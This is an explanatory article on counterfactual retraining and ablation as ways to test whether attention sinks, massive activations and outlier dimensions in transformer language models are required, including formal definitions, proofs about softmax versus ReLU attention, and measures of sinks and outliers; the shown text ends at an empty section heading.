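# Counterfactual retraining as a test of whether a neural network structure is required by its task

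## What retraining can show that removing a part cannot

Counterfactual retraining tests whether a neural network needs a structure that researchers have found inside it. They train the network again with one condition changed, such as the random starting point, the training algorithm or a piece of the architecture, and check whether the structure forms again and whether the new network does its task as well as the old one. The best-studied cases are attention sinks and activation outliers, two unusual features of large language models. Ablation, an older method that takes much less computation, removes or alters the structure in the trained network and measures how much worse the network performs. The two methods have produced seemingly contradictory results on the same outliers.

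### Training, loss and the transformer

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A language model takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its loss on a text of $T$ tokens is the average of the negative log probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

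$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Papers often report the perplexity instead, which is $e^L$. A perplexity of 5 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a guess at the roll of a fair five-sided die, so lower is better.

The optimizer is the rule that uses the slope of the loss to change the weights. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A new seed gives different final weights even if nothing else changes. The setup is everything the researcher fixes before training, namely the architecture, normalization, optimizer, hyperparameters, loss, data and seed.

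Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token, the hidden state, with 4,096 entries in Meta's LLaMA2-7B. A stack of blocks processes these vectors in turn, and each block adds its output to what is already there:

$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Because blocks only add, a large value that one block adds stays until another block adds its opposite. The normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size before the block uses it. A common version, RMSNorm, computes $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$ for a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, then usually multiplies each entry by a learned scale.

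The blocks alternate between two kinds. A feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately, while an attention block moves information between tokens. It does so through several heads working side by side. Each head computes three short vectors for every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ is $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of these vectors, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

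$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The weights in each row are positive and must sum to one.

### Sinks and outliers

Softmax cannot give every token a weight of zero, but it can put nearly all the weight on a token that contributes little. For example, a token might be able to attend to four tokens, itself included, none of them relevant to what the head does. Four equal scores give weights of 0.25 each, and the head adds a blend of four irrelevant values to the residual stream. Scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.948, 0.017, 0.017 and 0.017. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head then adds almost nothing, which makes it a no-op.

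Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found this pattern across many heads and layers of several language models and called the tokens that draw the weight "attention sinks". They are usually the first tokens of the text, which every later token can attend to. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a long book in memory, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens alongside the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Perplexity was 5.60 with four line breaks in place of those first tokens, so their meaning hardly matters. The small example above shows why losing the sink does so much harm. Without the first token, the other three weights rise from 0.017 to 0.333 each, so a head that had been adding almost nothing adds the full blend.

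Tokens that act as sinks often also have a few extremely large values in their hidden states. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a hidden-state value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a hidden state qualified. They were always in the same two dimensions and appeared only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

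Normalization connects these values to the sinks. RMSNorm turns a hidden state of (1000, 1, 1, 1) into about (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002). It turns (1000, 3, −2, 1) into almost the same vector, because the one huge entry determines nearly all of the vector's length. Any token with a massive activation therefore gets nearly the same key whatever its content, and training can shape the queries to match that key.

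Outlier dimensions differ from massive activations because they are large at most tokens rather than at a few. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found them while investigating why large models failed when stored in 8-bit numbers. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 outlying values per 2,048-token sequence, all in six dimensions. Sun and colleagues found no overlap between these dimensions and the ones with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and 13B. This separation does not hold in every model. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, report a dimension of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model from Alibaba, that is raised at most tokens and massive at the first token.

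### Removing the outliers from a finished model

In a 2022 ablation experiment, Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier dimensions, at most seven of them, to zero in models of up to 13 billion parameters. On average, the largest weight in each row of the attention matrix fell from about 40% to about 20%, and perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%. When they zeroed seven random dimensions as a control, perplexity rose by 0.1%.

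Two years later, Sun and colleagues did the same to massive activations, intervening only at the layer where they first appear. They also tried a gentler change, replacing each massive activation with its average over 100 other texts. The perplexities below are for Wikipedia text, and the accuracies are averages over five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
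|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing an equal number of ordinary values did no harm. So the trained model needs the massive activations to be present, but doesn't rely on them for information about the particular text. They work like a bias term, a constant the model adds regardless of input, and the paper's abstract calls them "indispensable".

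Newer work has found the same kind of damage, but only in some models. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, zeroed the four largest activations in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, and its accuracy dropped from 63.5% to 26.0%. Zeroing four random activations left it at 63.7%. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, ran the same kind of test on a wide range of models. Perplexity rose from 9 to over 6,000 in LLaMA-3.2-1B but changed by less than 1% in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. They found no clear predictor of which models will collapse.

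### Training a model that never forms them

"Indispensable" looks like a strong word next to another experiment in the same 2024 paper. Sun and colleagues reasoned that if massive activations exist to give attention a constant term, then a model that gets such a term directly should have no use for them. They gave each attention head an extra key $k'$ and an extra value $v'$, both learned in training and belonging to no token. The attention weights become

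$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

and the leftover weight goes to $v'$. The weights on the real tokens no longer have to sum to one.

They then trained three versions of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019: a standard one, one with an extra learnable token in front of every text, and one with the extra keys and values. Each was trained for 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens, and all three reached the same score on held-out text, 3.04. This is probably a loss, equivalent to a perplexity of about 21. The paper labels it a perplexity, but 3.04 would be far too low for a model of this kind. Massive activations formed in the first two models but not in the third.

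The sink remained in the third model, but it moved from the text to the added key, which received most of the attention from the first layer onwards. Three other ways of adding a bias, including one with the extra key and value fixed at zero, did not eliminate the massive activations.

This comparison is weak evidence on its own because it rests on one training run of each kind. A more serious problem is that the ablations were on LLaMA2 and the retraining was on GPT-2, which later tests suggest performs almost as well when its massive activations are set to zero. When Owen and colleagues repeated the retraining for longer, GPT-2's outliers again lost most of their size, but the model scored lower than the standard one throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. In a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, the extra keys and values did not reduce the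 largest activation, which rose from 1,416 to 1,512.

Other changes to the setup have since closed the gap. In the same LLaMA-style model, Owen and colleagues combined the extra keys and values with a method that holds the spread of the weights near a target during training. The largest activation fell to 158, and average benchmark accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 50.3% for the standard model. OpenAI's released model GPT-OSS also has learnable sinks built in, and Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in it, although its outlier dimensions remained. So removing the massive activations from a finished LLaMA-style model can make it collapse, yet such a model can be trained without them and perform about as well.

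### Why both results hold

Retraining lets the rest of the network develop without the part, whereas removing the part from a trained network leaves the rest as it was. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines an ablated model as one in which a single component's value changes and everything else stays the same. But everything else was shaped by training alongside that component. Suppose an early block always adds 1,000 to some number and a late block always subtracts 1,000. Deleting only the early block would put every answer off by 1,000, even though a network trained with neither block would answer fine.

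Real transformers do something quite close to this. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026, a different group from the 2024 one) traced massive activations to one or two early blocks that write the huge values into the residual stream, and to a few late blocks that write nearly equal values of the opposite sign. The blocks in between have also adapted to the huge values. If the first entry of the earlier hidden state (1000, 1, 1, 1) is set to zero, the other three come out of RMSNorm at about 1.15 instead of 0.002, nearly 600 times larger. The later weights were never trained on such inputs at that token, so it is unsurprising that the output degrades severely.

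Li and Janson separate two sources of damage from removing a component. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried, and what they call spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may conflict with the rest of the computation. Zero is a poor replacement, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. On a name-completion task in GPT-2, Li and Janson searched for the constant that did the least harm, and for the median component it caused only 11% of the damage that zeroing did.

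A better replacement value improves an ablation but does not make it equivalent to retraining. Setting massive activations to their mean did no harm in LLaMA2 because it kept them large. Whatever the replacement value, the other weights are still the ones that formed with the structure present. Ablation therefore examines only one solution to the training problem, and finding out whether there are others requires training.

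Retraining can also show that one structure does not require another, even when removing the second from a trained model eliminates the first. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes an ablation of LLaMA3 8B that blocks the massive activation at the first token, after which no attention sinks form at any depth. LLaMA3 8B therefore relies on massive activations to form sinks, but other models can form sinks without them. When the 2026 group trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a different normalization, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, but perplexity was 10.0 against 10.1 and sinks became more common.

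Researchers in image recognition had earlier tested networks by deleting the parts of the input they supposedly relied on and measuring the fall in accuracy. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argued that such a fall is ambiguous, because the network was not trained on inputs with parts missing. Retraining on the altered inputs gave a much smaller drop. The paper also describes a weakness of retraining. If the deleted information exists elsewhere in the input, the new network can use that copy, and accuracy may not fall even though the original network relied on what was deleted. Retraining is therefore unsuitable for finding out what a particular network uses. For example, an engineer who wants to compress LLaMA2-7B has to protect its massive activations, even though some other model could have done without them.

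### Three things "required" can mean

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the word "required", which covers three claims of rising strength.

- **Required by the trained network:** these particular weights fail without the structure. Ablation can support this, and for the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B it does.
- **Required by the setup:** every good solution that this architecture, optimizer, data and so on can reach has the structure. Testing this takes further training runs within the setup, for instance with new seeds.
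- **Required by the task:** every good solution has the structure, whichever of the setups under consideration produced it. A single well-performing network without the structure is enough to refute this.

Attention sinks may be a structure that the architecture requires but the task does not. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports sinks in many kinds of language models, even small ones, but none in models of up to a billion parameters whose attention weights did not have to sum to one. Next-token prediction at that scale evidently does not require a sink, though ordinary softmax attention may well require one.

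These definitions depend on what counts as a "good solution". The three GPT-2 models had equal loss but different HellaSwag scores, and models with equal loss may also differ in robustness. In the Shakespeare model, Fahradyan and colleagues measured the share of predictions that stayed the same under small, deliberately harmful changes to the input. Zeroing the four largest activations cut that share from 59% to 2%. This is an ablation, so the result is as ambiguous as any other ablation's, but it suggests an effect on robustness that a comparison of losses would miss.

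Retraining can also show that a structure returns under a design meant to prevent it. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, split the residual stream into a working part and a protected part for the answer, on the theory that massive activations arise because a single stream has to serve both purposes. Outliers still formed in the protected part, concentrated on the first token, and perplexity was about the same. Vemula takes this as evidence that the outliers are functional. The result does count against the single-stream theory, but the redesigned model still had softmax attention, so the setup could require the outliers rather than the task. Another model in the same comparison supports this possibility. It kept the single stream, normalized its queries and keys, and reached a similar perplexity with a much weaker outlier that no longer favoured the first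 token.

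## Stating what the structure is supposed to be required by

A claim that some structure is required has to name the models it covers and say how well a model must perform to count. Researchers can settle both before they train anything. In full, the claim is that structure $S$ is required by a task within a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ if every model in the class whose loss is within a margin $m$ of the best has $S$. If $L(f)$ is the loss of a model $f$ and $L^*$ is the best loss in the class, the good models are

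$$R = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + m \}$$

and $S$ is required if every model in $R$ has it.

Statisticians call $R$ the Rashomon set. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it this way, except that any reference model can replace the best one, and argues for exploring the set to find models with another desirable property, such as being easy to interpret. Counterfactual retraining searches it for a model without $S$. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) also describes a version with a fixed cutoff on the loss, and explicitly adds the reference model to the set so that it cannot be empty. An empty set would be a problem here too, because if no model meets the cutoff, the claim that every good model has $S$ is trivially true for any $S$.

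### How the answer depends on the wording

If the loss cutoff stays the same, widening the class of models makes the claim stronger, because more models could turn out to lack $S$. Suppose the best model in a class has a loss of 3.00 and the margin is 0.02, so the cutoff is 3.02. A model without sinks that has a loss of 3.01 is then a counterexample. If a new architecture that reaches 2.90 and always has sinks is added, the cutoff falls to 2.92, the model without sinks no longer counts as good, and sinks become "required" in the wider class. Fixing the cutoff at 3.02 beforehand avoids this.

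The margin has a similar effect. A wide margin includes poor models, and a poor enough model needs no structure. A very narrow margin includes only a few models, which may share a feature by chance, and it may exclude the original setup rerun with a new seed.

How narrowly the claim describes $S$ also matters. At its narrowest, $S$ is a particular circuit, the specific components that produce a sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, mentions a related study that identified one such circuit in GPT-2. That study showed that sinks can persist without the circuit's components, so sinks might be required even though this circuit isn't.

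The structure can be described more broadly as an attention pattern, or more broadly still as the function that the pattern serves. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, calls an attention sink's function "abstention" and lists other mechanisms that provide it, such as a gate that uses the query to shrink a head's output. A task could therefore require abstention without requiring sinks.

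The attention pattern also doesn't show what function a sink serves. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) examined sinks in DINOv2-G, a large image model. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, which makes the head a no-op. Others had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every token, which they call broadcasting. In ablations on pretrained image models, zeroing the sink's value had little effect for no-op sinks and a large effect for broadcasting sinks. A claim that "sinks are required" doesn't distinguish between these two functions.

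Even a claim that a structure is required by a function must state the function precisely. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) distinguish a head that outputs zero from one that only stops tokens from mixing. They prove that under certain geometric conditions, a head can output zero only by forming a sink, and they found that these conditions hold in pretrained language models. But a head can stop tokens from mixing without a sink, by having each token attend to itself. Such heads are fairly common. In GPT-2 medium, 6% of heads put at least 40% of their attention on the token itself, as do 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B.

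### Solutions that exist and solutions that training finds

"Every good model has a sink" could mean that no good model without a sink exists, or only that training never finds such a model. Retraining samples the models that training finds, which can be a small fraction of those the architecture can represent.

Clear examples of this gap exist outside the study of sinks. Transformers with suitable weights can compute the majority function, which outputs whichever of two values is more common in its input, but *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) argues that gradient descent, the usual training method, fails to find such weights. *Mind The Gap* (2025) discusses networks whose weights come directly from a program, without training. These networks perform well on some fairly simple problems where ordinary training does not find the program.

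*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) has perhaps the simplest case, an artificial language in which every text is one symbol repeated. A transformer can in principle get arbitrarily close to zero loss on it, however many symbols the language has. But when the researchers trained a model with 106 million parameters (excluding embeddings) on vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols, learning became harder as the vocabulary grew.

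The same gap could make a sink look required when it isn't. Fesser and colleagues trained a single attention head to output zero for about half of its input tokens and to copy the rest. In principle, a head can output zero by mixing several value vectors that cancel out, but in the runs they tested, training always produced a sink with a value vector near zero. These runs are good evidence of what training produces on this task, but they don't rule out the alternatives.

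One reason training might favour sinks is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training includes. Súkeník and colleagues compared the penalty on the query and key weights for sinks and for tokens that attend to themselves, in a simple case where all the token vectors are at right angles. The penalty grows with the square root of the number of tokens for a sink, but in proportion to the number of tokens when they attend to themselves. At 1,024 tokens, the penalty for a sink is 32 times smaller. So even if self-attending heads would do the job equally well, training could produce sinks with every seed.

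The definition can express either claim, depending on the class $\mathcal{F}$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every setting of the weights, the claim is about existence. If it contains only the networks that training can reach from a given setup, the claim is that the setup requires the structure. A proof about every setting of the weights also applies to the networks that training finds, but training runs can't establish a claim about every setting, however many are done.

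### The four possible outcomes

A retrained model either has the structure or lacks it, and its performance either stays within the cutoff or does not.

| Structure | Performance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Kept | $S$ is not required in any class that includes this model |
| Present | Kept | Supports the claim that $S$ is required, but does not prove it |
| Absent | Lost | Fits the claim, but the change may have hurt performance in some other way |
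| Present | Lost | No bearing on the claim, because the model is not a good one |

The top two rows differ in how informative they are. One good model without $S$ refutes the general claim, provided that $S$ has not just moved somewhere the measurement misses. Finding $S$ in good models can only add support, even when many models have it. If one good run in ten lacks the structure, twenty independent good runs would still all have it about 12% of the time. Those runs would also all come from a single setup, leaving every other setup untested.

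However, a refutation applies only to the class of networks considered. For example, the sink-free language models whose attention weights did not have to sum to one do not show whether softmax attention requires a sink.

### A task that requires a sink under softmax attention

Ran-Milo instead proves that a sink is required for a small artificial task. The task imitates the behavior of attention heads in real language models, such as one in Gemma 7B that acts at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. The input is a sequence with a start token, one trigger token at a random later position, and ordinary tokens everywhere else. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero.

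Each token is a vector. Its first three entries mark it as a start, trigger or ordinary token, and the remaining entries are random content. Here is an example with four tokens and two content entries:

| Position | Kind | Vector | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | Ordinary | (0, 0, 1, 0.4, −0.2) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | Trigger | (0, 1, 0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2) |
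| 4 | Ordinary | (0, 0, 1, −0.5, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

The loss is the worst case: the largest distance between the model's output and the correct output at any position of any possible input. The model is a single attention head with no residual stream and no feed-forward block, so its output at position $i$ is

$$f(x)_i = \sum_{k \le i} a_{ik} V x_k$$

where $a_{ik}$ are the softmax weights and the matrix $V$ turns each token into its value.

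Ran-Milo's first theorem applies to any choice of sink strength, $1-\varepsilon$, and frequency, $1-\delta$. For each choice, there is a loss $\eta$ small enough that every model with loss at most $\eta$ has the sink. This means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs, every position except the trigger gives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention to the start token. Softmax models can get arbitrarily close to zero loss, so some models always meet this loss bound.

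### How the proof works

The head has two obvious ways to output zero. It can attend to a token whose value is zero, or $V$ can turn the ordinary tokens into zero. The proof shows that if $V$ did this, the head could not compute the average at the trigger.

1. The start token can only attend to itself, so the output there is $Vx_1$. The correct output is zero, which means that $Vx_1$ has length at most $\eta$.
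2. Put an ordinary token $x$ straight after the start token. The output is now a weighted sum of $Vx_1$ and $Vx$, and it must again be within $\eta$ of zero. So the weight on $x$ times the length of $Vx$ is at most $2\eta$. With two ordinary tokens after the start, the same reasoning gives a limit of $4\eta$ for the attention that the later one pays to the earlier one. In a longer sequence more tokens compete for attention, so these weights can only shrink and the limits still hold.
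3. Now suppose that the sink is often missing, however small the loss gets. The attention that the start token doesn't receive has to go to ordinary tokens. There are only finitely many positions, so at one of them an ordinary token must often receive at least some fixed weight $\gamma$. By step 2, the value $Vx$ of such a token has length at most $4\eta/\gamma$. As the loss shrinks, $V$ all but erases these tokens.
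4. The content entries come from a continuous distribution, and the erased tokens turn up with a probability that does not shrink with the loss. There must therefore be two of them, $z$ and $z'$, that differ by a fixed amount in one content entry and agree in all the others.
5. Build two sequences that consist of the start token, then $z$ or $z'$, then the same trigger $t$. The correct outputs at the trigger are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$, which are a fixed distance apart. But $V$ has nearly erased everything except the trigger, so both actual outputs are close to multiples of $Vt$ and can differ only along that one direction. With at least two content entries available, it is always possible to pick $z$ and $z'$ so that they differ substantially in some other direction. The model then has to be wrong by a fixed amount on at least one of the sequences, which contradicts a loss near zero.

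The proof first shows that the trigger receives almost no attention from positions after it. The trigger's value must be large, because the head has to reproduce the trigger when it comes straight after the start token. Giving that value much weight at later positions would therefore spoil the zero output. Moving the trigger to the end of the sequence then turns these positions into ones before the trigger, which the five steps already cover.

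Step 2 also rules out the values of several tokens cancelling out, because each token has to give a near-zero output when it follows the start token alone. Súkeník and colleagues point out that this depends on the strong assumption that any pair of tokens that can occur together in a sequence can also occur at positions 2 and 3, which is not true of real text. Their own theorem does not need this assumption, and it implies a sharper form of Ran-Milo's result. Once the loss is small enough, the attention on the start token is at least $1 - C\eta$ at every position except the trigger, for a constant $C$ that depends only on the length of the token vectors and the distribution of their content. Halving the permitted loss therefore halves how far this attention can fall below 1, and if the margin is loose enough, the formula guarantees nothing.

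### The same task under ReLU attention

ReLU attention replaces the softmax with a rule that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive scores unchanged. Ran-Milo then divides the result by the number of tokens so far, not counting the start token. The attention weights no longer have to sum to one. Another of Ran-Milo's theorems gives explicit parameters for a ReLU attention head that achieves zero loss and puts no attention on the start token.

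The construction takes only a few lines. Let the score between position $i$ and an earlier or equal position $k$ be

$$s_{ik} = x_{i,2}\,(x_{k,2} + x_{k,3})$$

where $x_{i,2}$ is the trigger entry of token $i$ and $x_{k,3}$ is the ordinary-token entry of token $k$. If token $i$ is not the trigger, $x_{i,2}$ is zero, so every score is zero and so is the output. If it is the trigger, the score is 1 for every ordinary token and for the trigger itself, and 0 for the start token. In the example above, the weights at position 3 are 0, ½ and ½, which give exactly the right average.

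Whether this task requires a sink therefore depends on the class: it does within single-layer softmax attention, but not in any class that also includes ReLU attention. Neither result required training. Ran-Milo notes that the proof extends to any attention function whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant, as long as adding a token never raises the weight on another. ReLU attention fails the condition on the sum. A softmax with a learned extra entry in its denominator can fail it too, since nearly all the weight can go to the extra entry.

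Ran-Milo then trained both kinds of model on sequences of 16 tokens. On 1,000 test inputs with the trigger at position 8, the softmax head put nearly all its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger. The ReLU head put almost none there and was about as accurate. Models with two layers of two heads each, this time with residual connections, showed the same difference.

These experiments add to the theorem by showing that the trained softmax models formed sinks long before the loss was low enough for Ran-Milo's proof to guarantee them. Training stopped when the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01. With 16 tokens and the constants in the proof, the theorem guarantees a sink of strength 0.9 on 90% of inputs only at a loss below roughly 0.000002.

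Ran-Milo concludes that the softmax constraint, rather than the structure of the task, is the fundamental driver of sinks. This seems to go a little too far, because the proof uses the zero outputs at almost every step. Fesser and colleagues also trained a model on a version of their no-op task in which almost no token required a zero output, and they used it as their comparison model without a sink. The sink becomes necessary when a model with softmax attention is trained on a task that requires zero outputs, and both conditions are needed.

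### How far the result carries

The theorem is hard to apply to language models mainly because next-token prediction does not require any particular head to output zero. Zero is the correct answer at nearly every position in the artificial task, but a head's output in a language model is an intermediate step, and a later block could cancel an unwanted contribution or make use of it. The theorem implies that a head needs something like a sink if it must be able to switch off completely. It does not show whether good language models need such heads, and training language models with other attention functions is a more direct way to find out.

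The worst-case loss is also much stricter than the average loss that language models are trained on. A model with a low average loss can be badly wrong on rare inputs, but the proof relies on the output being nearly right for every input, including very short ones.

Ran-Milo's remaining theorem, which covers models with several layers, is weaker. If the loss is small enough and the trigger is at position 3 or later, then with high probability at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions, but the theorem does not specify which layer. The required loss also shrinks quickly with depth. If no layer has a sink, the second token keeps at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its own attention in each of the $D$ layers, so its overall weight is at least $\varepsilon^D$, and its value can have length up to $2\eta/\varepsilon^D$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four layers, that limit is 20,000 times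 the loss, so the argument works only if the loss is tiny.

The theorem also assumes one head per layer and no residual connections. In the experiments that relaxed both assumptions, sinks were common but not universal. One head in the last layer of a four-layer softmax model gave almost no attention to the start token, although the model had a low loss and other heads had strong sinks. The claim that every head requires a sink is therefore false for this model, but the network may still require one somewhere.

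## Measuring the structure and the variation between seeds

Retraining a network with only a different seed somewhat changes both its performance and how much of the structure it has. Researchers therefore need to choose their measures and learn how much those measures vary between seeds before changing anything else. Otherwise they may attribute a difference to a new optimizer or architecture when a new seed would also have produced it.

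### Measuring sinks

The simplest measure of an attention sink is the sink mass, the average share of attention that the other tokens give to the first one. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, define it as

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{LH(T-1)}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=2}^{T} a^{(l,h)}_{i1}$$

for a text of $T$ tokens and a model with $L$ softmax attention layers of $H$ heads each. The sum skips the first token's own row, because that token can only attend to itself.

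A model without sinks still has a sink mass above zero. If token $i$ spreads its attention evenly over the $i$ tokens it can attend to, the first token gets $1/i$, which averages 0.044 for a text of 96 tokens. Rizwan and colleagues compare their results with $1/T$, or about 0.010, which is the even share for the last token only. This baseline exaggerates how far a model is from having no sink.

The sink ratio counts heads instead. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* first gives each token $k$ an importance score, the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens:

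$$\alpha_k^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a^{(l,h)}_{ik}$$

The sink ratio is then the share of heads in which the first token's score exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{Sink}_1^{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\alpha_1^{(l,h)} > \varepsilon\right]$$

The usual settings are $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.074 at that length, so the threshold is about four times that score. The paper acknowledges that there is no principled way to find the best threshold, and uses 0.3 because it is fairly strict and the result doesn't depend too heavily on the length of the text.

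The sink ratio counts only heads above a threshold, so it can miss a lot of attention to the first token. Suppose every head in one model gives the first token 25% of its attention, while in another model a quarter of the heads give it 91% and the rest give it 3%. Both models have a sink mass of 0.25, but the sink ratio is 0% in the first and 25% in the second.

Both measures also depend on the text and its length. In Mistral-7B, 97.5% of heads have a sink on ordinary text and 75.2% on random tokens, but none do on a text that repeats a single token. In the repeated text every token has the same hidden state, so they all have massive activations and the attention spreads out among them. In Rizwan and colleagues' small baseline model, the sink mass fell from 0.316 on texts of 96 tokens to 0.126 on texts of 768. Two models can therefore be compared only on the same texts, cut to the same length.

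Wang checks whether a sink makes the head a no-op by dividing the average length of the first token's value vector by the average for later tokens. This ratio was 0.42 in one run of a standard 124-million-parameter model.

### Measuring outliers

For outliers, the most common measure is the largest activation, the largest absolute value anywhere in the hidden states:

$$M = \max_{l,i,j} \left| h^{(l)}_{ij} \right|$$

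where $l$ is the layer, $i$ the token and $j$ the dimension. Rizwan and colleagues instead take the largest value at each layer and average over the layers. The two can differ greatly. If the largest value is 1,000 at two of 33 layers and 10 at the others, $M$ is 1,000 but the average is 70.

Kurtosis measures how far a few entries dominate the rest. For a hidden state with $d$ entries and mean $\bar h$, it is

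$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (h_j - \bar h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (h_j - \bar h)^2\right)^2}$$

Entries drawn from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of about 3. Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each entry's deviation from the mean, which gives extreme entries much more weight, so a single huge entry can raise the kurtosis into the hundreds or thousands.

The two measures can disagree about whether a change to the setup removed "the outlier". Here are three invented hidden states with 1,000 entries each:

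| Hidden state | Largest activation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Original: one entry of 1,000, the rest 1 or −1 | 1,000 | 996 |
| Every entry divided by 10 | 100 | 996 |
| 100 entries of 1,000 or −1,000, the rest 1 or −1 | 1,000 | 10 |

Judged by the largest activation, the second hidden state has lost most of its outlier and the third has kept it, but kurtosis gives the opposite result. In a model with RMSNorm, kurtosis is the better guide to the second hidden state, because normalization removes the overall scale and the next block receives exactly the same input as before. Storing the activations in 8-bit numbers would also be as hard as before, because the one large entry still sets the range. But kurtosis doesn't measure the size of the values, which matters if they exceed what the number format can hold.

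### A baseline run

Shangwen Sun and colleagues, who in 2026 traced massive activations to a few early blocks, trained a baseline model and then many variants that each changed one part of the setup. The baseline is a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers of 32 heads each. It has RMSNorm before every block and was trained with AdamW, which includes weight decay. The stated training budget is 100 billion tokens, but the listed 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens come to only 10 billion. The trained baseline had a perplexity of 10.1, a sink ratio of 46.0% and a largest activation of 3,818.

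Their sink ratio differs slightly from the one above. A head counts if any token in the first half of the text, not just the first token, has a score above 0.3. This catches a sink that has moved to an early full stop, for example. However, they divide each token's total attention by $T$, even though fewer tokens can attend to later ones. If token 30 of 64 receives half the attention of each of the 35 tokens that can attend to it, its score is 0.27 and the head doesn't count. The score would be 0.5 under the original definition.

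The original definition gave a sink ratio of 92.5% for Meta's own LLaMA2-7B, twice the baseline's. The baseline's shorter training probably explains much of the gap, since the ratio rose to 63.3% when the group doubled the number of training tokens. The new definition can't explain it, because the first token's score is the same under both definitions and counting other tokens can only raise the ratio.

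Rounding limits what a comparison with the baseline can show. A listed perplexity of 10.1 could be anything from 10.05 to 10.15, which is a loss of 2.308 to 2.317 nats (the unit of a loss based on natural logarithms). Two models listed at 10.1 could therefore differ by almost 0.01 nats, which is as large as many of the effects that researchers look for. The group also did not report how much its results vary between seeds, so if a variant has a sink ratio of 42%, either the change or a new seed could have removed a few sinks. A fall in the largest activation from 3,818 to 153 is much harder to attribute to the seed.

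### What recurs between seeds

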